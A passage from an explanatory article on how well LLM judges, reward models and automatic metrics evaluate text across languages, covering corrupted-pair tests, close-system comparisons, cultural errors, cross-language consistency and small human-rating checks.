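The results also depend on the model and prompt used to write the corrupted outputs. For English summaries, one combination gave a meta-correlation of 0.04 and another gave 0.83. A team without human ratings couldn't tell which result was closer to its own case.

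### Why the size of the correlation doesn't carry over

A high meta-correlation means the two rankings are similar, but the correlations themselves can still differ. With Llama 4 Scout's damaged texts (and examples in the prompt), the 2022 version of COMET had a correlation of 0.46 with damage in Hausa, but only 0.27 with human ratings. On the Czech questions, its correlation was lower with damage (0.20) than with human ratings (0.54).

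A metric can rank damaged texts in the wrong order and still agree weakly with people about real answers. On the Czech questions, BLEU, counting runs of up to four words, had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings but −0.30 on texts damaged by Llama 3.3 when prompted without examples, where it tended to score the more damaged texts higher. This is probably because the least damaged texts were paraphrases, which overlap metrics tend to score low.

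None of the 28 settings involved an LLM judge or a reward model, and there is less evidence for those. Chang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's evaluations were most reliable in German, the language in which it also reacted most strongly to edited summaries. But of the three judges Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-6.1 was the best on exam answers and slightly the worst on human preferences.

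### Real systems differ less than damaged copies do

Developers often use an evaluator to find out whether a small change has improved their system. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) checked how well popular evaluators do this for chatbots. One of them, AlpacaEval, has an LLM judge compare a chatbot's replies to 805 prompts with those of a fixed reference chatbot. The chatbot's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. The researchers compared scores like these with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between replies from two anonymous chatbots.

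They calculated Kendall's coefficient for all pairs of chatbots, then for pairs whose scores on the evaluator were close:

| Evaluator | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Recent papers that use these evaluators typically report improvements of two points. If there were no ties, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval would agree with people on about 93% of all pairs but only 60% of the close ones. Agreement on close pairs was also low with 20 other reference chatbots. When these chatbots were divided into four groups by strength, the groups' average coefficients for close pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.14.

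Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the evaluator is least decisive on pairs with similar scores, and the human ranking of two similar chatbots is uncertain too. But a developer who sees a gain of two points is also comparing systems with similar scores.

*M-RewardBench* shows a similar drop for single texts. Its translation test uses sets of five translations that people had rated. The easy pairs contrast the best translation with the worst, and the hard pairs contrast two from the middle with similar ratings. GPT-4o chose the better translation in 93% of the easy pairs and 72% of the hard ones. For English-to-German translations, its accuracy fell from 95% to 61%.

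Most corrupted pairs are closer to the easy kind. A team can add milder damage, but without human ratings it won't know whether the damage is as small as the difference between its two systems.

Judging corrupted pairs is in one respect harder than comparing systems, because each verdict concerns a single text. A comparison of systems averages over many outputs, so random mistakes tend to cancel out. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* lists translation evaluators that judged about 83% to 88% of system comparisons correctly, but only about 51% to 55% of comparisons between single segments. An evaluator that scores slightly above chance on corrupted pairs could therefore be useful for comparing two systems on thousands of outputs, if its mistakes don't consistently favour one of them.

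The reverse inference, from a pass to agreement with people, is riskier. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) cites research on conversational systems in which evaluators ranked the systems perfectly, but their agreement with people on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

### Errors that corruption rules don't produce

Corruption rules mostly add errors that are easy to define, such as a wrong number or a missing word. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether LLM judges can find errors that depend on knowing a culture. Its 1,050 responses are stories, creative ideas and advice for people in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One story set in Bangladesh places a character in a coffee shop where local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another, set in Indonesia, describes jasmine as a pleasant city smell, though many people there associate it with funerals.

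Native speakers and two language models marked errors in the responses, and the researchers kept only the errors that every human validator accepted. The judges then had to find the same errors. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of them, and 46% of the passages it marked were real errors. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.51.

The six best judges found surface errors more often than errors that required a deeper knowledge of the culture:

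| Type of error | Share found, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | 36–72% |
| Wrong fact about a culture | 38–69% |
| Wrong connotation, as with jasmine | 25–55% |
| Concept drawn too broadly or too narrowly | 28–47% |
| Missing cultural context | 19–31% |

These figures may be inflated, because earlier versions of two of the judges had helped to find the errors. When the researchers counted only errors that people had found, no judge found more than 48% of them. The results also don't show how well the judges would choose between two versions of a story. A judge could fail to mark the coffee shop as an error and still prefer a version with a tea stall.

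Shuffled words and changed facts belong in the first two rows of the table, so passing a test made of them is weak evidence about the other three. A native speaker could write pairs for those rows, for example by replacing a tea stall with a coffee shop in a good story. The prompt may need changing too. Gemma 4 31B's detection rate for deeper errors rose by 6.8 percentage points when the prompt included definitions and examples of all the error types. Examples of surface errors alone made it worse at finding four of the five deeper types.

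An easy test gives us reason to doubt a pass, but not a failure. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) recommends tests on which an ideal evaluator would always get a perfect score, because any shortfall then reveals a weakness in the evaluator. A judge that can't detect shuffled words in Yoruba is unlikely to notice a wrong connotation. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes an earlier test in which ROUGE sometimes gave higher scores to more heavily corrupted summaries. This result is enough to rule out ROUGE for checking facts, even if the corruptions were artificial.

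### Tests with real replies

M-RewardBench (2024) was the first large test of reward models in many languages. It translated an English set of preferred and rejected replies into 23 languages by machine and filtered out bad translations. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish agreed with 94% to 98% of the final labels.

The three models below show how much the effect of language varied:

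| Model | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, an LLM judge | 83.5% | 81.9% (Persian) | 85.2% (French) |
| URM, a reward model | 76.2% | 64.0% (Hebrew) | 79.8% (Spanish) |
| Tülu 2 13B, a chatbot used as a reward model | 68.1% | 57.5% (Persian) | 73.6% (German) |

LLM judges did about 3% worse on average than in English, and the other kinds of model did more than 8% worse. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a recent Skywork reward model, beat the original results. However, as with corrupted pairs, a tie is never the correct answer.

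*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had native or near-native speakers compare 2,205 pairs of chatbot replies in seven languages, including Yoruba and Urdu, on four specific criteria and overall quality. The speakers could declare ties. They judged the two replies equally safe in 95% of pairs and equally truthful in 72%. For overall quality, ties ranged from 2% of pairs in Hindi to 34% in Urdu.

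Of twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people most often, on 68.8% of verdicts. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched people on 66.0%. This comparison slightly understates the judge's performance, because it did much better than that rule on a measure that gives rare verdicts equal weight. Still, the comparison shows how much agreement with people depends on recognizing when two replies are equally good.

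Ten of the twelve judges also favoured longer replies more often than people did. Asking a judge for its reasons may not reveal such a bias, since Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges could give reasons that fitted their verdicts even when people disagreed with the verdicts.

### Accurate in each language but inconsistent between them

Suppose a judge compares the same 100 pairs of answers in French and Telugu and gets 90 right in each language. Its verdicts agree on every pair if it gets the same ten wrong in both languages, but differ on 20 pairs if the two sets of mistakes don't overlap. Accuracy is 90% either way, so consistency has to be measured separately. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reports both accuracy and a flip rate, which is how often a judge changes its choice when the same pair appears in English, Chinese or a mixture of the two.

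Fu and Liu used Fleiss' kappa instead, with each language treated as a separate rater:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The average kappa of about 0.3 over 25 languages is hard to interpret because every answer in the test was correct. In such a test, kappa can be low even when a judge rarely contradicts itself. On one set of questions in 11 languages, GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted 97.7% of the answers, with a kappa of only 0.14. A judge with that acceptance rate would agree with itself 95.4% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.14 means that its verdicts in two languages agreed about 96% of the time.

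GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.54 on summaries, the highest in the study, but it accepted only 65.6% of them. Chance agreement was about 55% and actual agreement about 79%. Its kappa was nearly four times that of GPT-3.5-Turbo on questions, yet its verdicts differed between languages about five times as often.

Some of the inconsistency was still serious. On maths answers, Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu agreed with its verdicts in English barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa, the two-rater version, was 0.002). Asking GPT-4o to explain its scores raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on the question set. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, and accuracy isn't a good guide to consistency either. In M-RewardBench, Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B, but its choices in other languages matched its English choices less often.

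Pairwise accuracy also doesn't detect inconsistency caused by greater leniency in some languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, reward models with over 95% pairwise accuracy could accept up to 34 percentage points more replies in one language than in another at the same cut-off. Newer, larger evaluators can have the same problem. When Qwen3-32B was used as a judge, the gap on safety prompts was 33 points.

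Separate cut-offs for each language would help only if a program identifies the language correctly. When the researchers put Hindi content inside English prompts, a standard tool labelled 44% of the prompts as English. The more lenient English cut-off then applied to those prompts, and the overall acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

### What to do after a pass or a failure

The table applies only if the team has already checked for ties, chance results and faulty data. Each result applies only to the language and types of corruption tested.

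| Result on corrupted pairs | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below chance | The evaluator favours this kind of damage, though its scores on real outputs may not be reversed | Don't use it without human ratings |
| About chance, with enough pairs | It can't reliably detect this damage | Don't use it where such errors matter |
| Well above chance on severe damage only | It can detect badly broken outputs | Use it as a filter, not to compare similar systems |
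| Well above chance on mild damage too, with no preference for originals over sham edits | It may be good enough to compare systems | Compare it with people on about 100 pairs |

Published studies can rarely replace that comparison with people. Mehrabi and colleagues used automatic judges to score several kinds of text in low-resource languages but had human ratings only for translation. In *MENLO* (2025), LLM judges compared two versions of a chatbot in 47 language varieties, but people checked the result in only ten, all higher-resource.

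*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) shows that a useful check can be small. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared roughly 100 pairs of replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. When neither the speaker nor the judge declared a tie, they chose the same reply 88% to 93% of the time. In most of the disagreements, one declared a tie and the other did not.

A team should show native speakers pairs of real outputs from the systems it wants to compare, in random order. Suppose the speakers prefer one output in each of 100 pairs, and the judge makes the same choice in 78. The 95% Wilson interval is 69% to 85%. The judge is clearly better than guessing on real outputs, but the sample is too small to show whether it agrees with people 70% or 84% of the time.

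The sample is also too small for fine comparisons between languages. If the judge agreed with people on 66 of 100 pairs in a second language, the gap would be 12 percentage points, with an interval from just below 0 to 24.

Ties reduce the number of useful pairs. If people declared ties as often as they did for overall quality in Urdu, the team would need about 150 pairs to get 100 with a clear preference. It should report the ties separately, along with how often the judge also declared a tie.

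A second speaker should rate at least some of the same pairs. If the two speakers agree only 80% of the time, a judge that agrees with one of them 78% of the time does about as well as another person would. Speakers should also rate correct use of the language separately from other qualities, because Arabov and Khaybullina found that judges were weakest at assessing it in Bashkir.

Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators an average of $25 an hour, and each pair took about 12 minutes, including written reasons for five separate verdicts. At that rate, 100 pairs would take one person 20 hours and cost a modest $500. A single verdict without reasons should take less time.

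If the judge agrees with people on 55 of the 100 pairs, the interval runs from 45% to 64%, so the judge may be no better than guessing on real outputs. The team can still use it to filter out the kinds of damage it detected, but people should decide which system is better.
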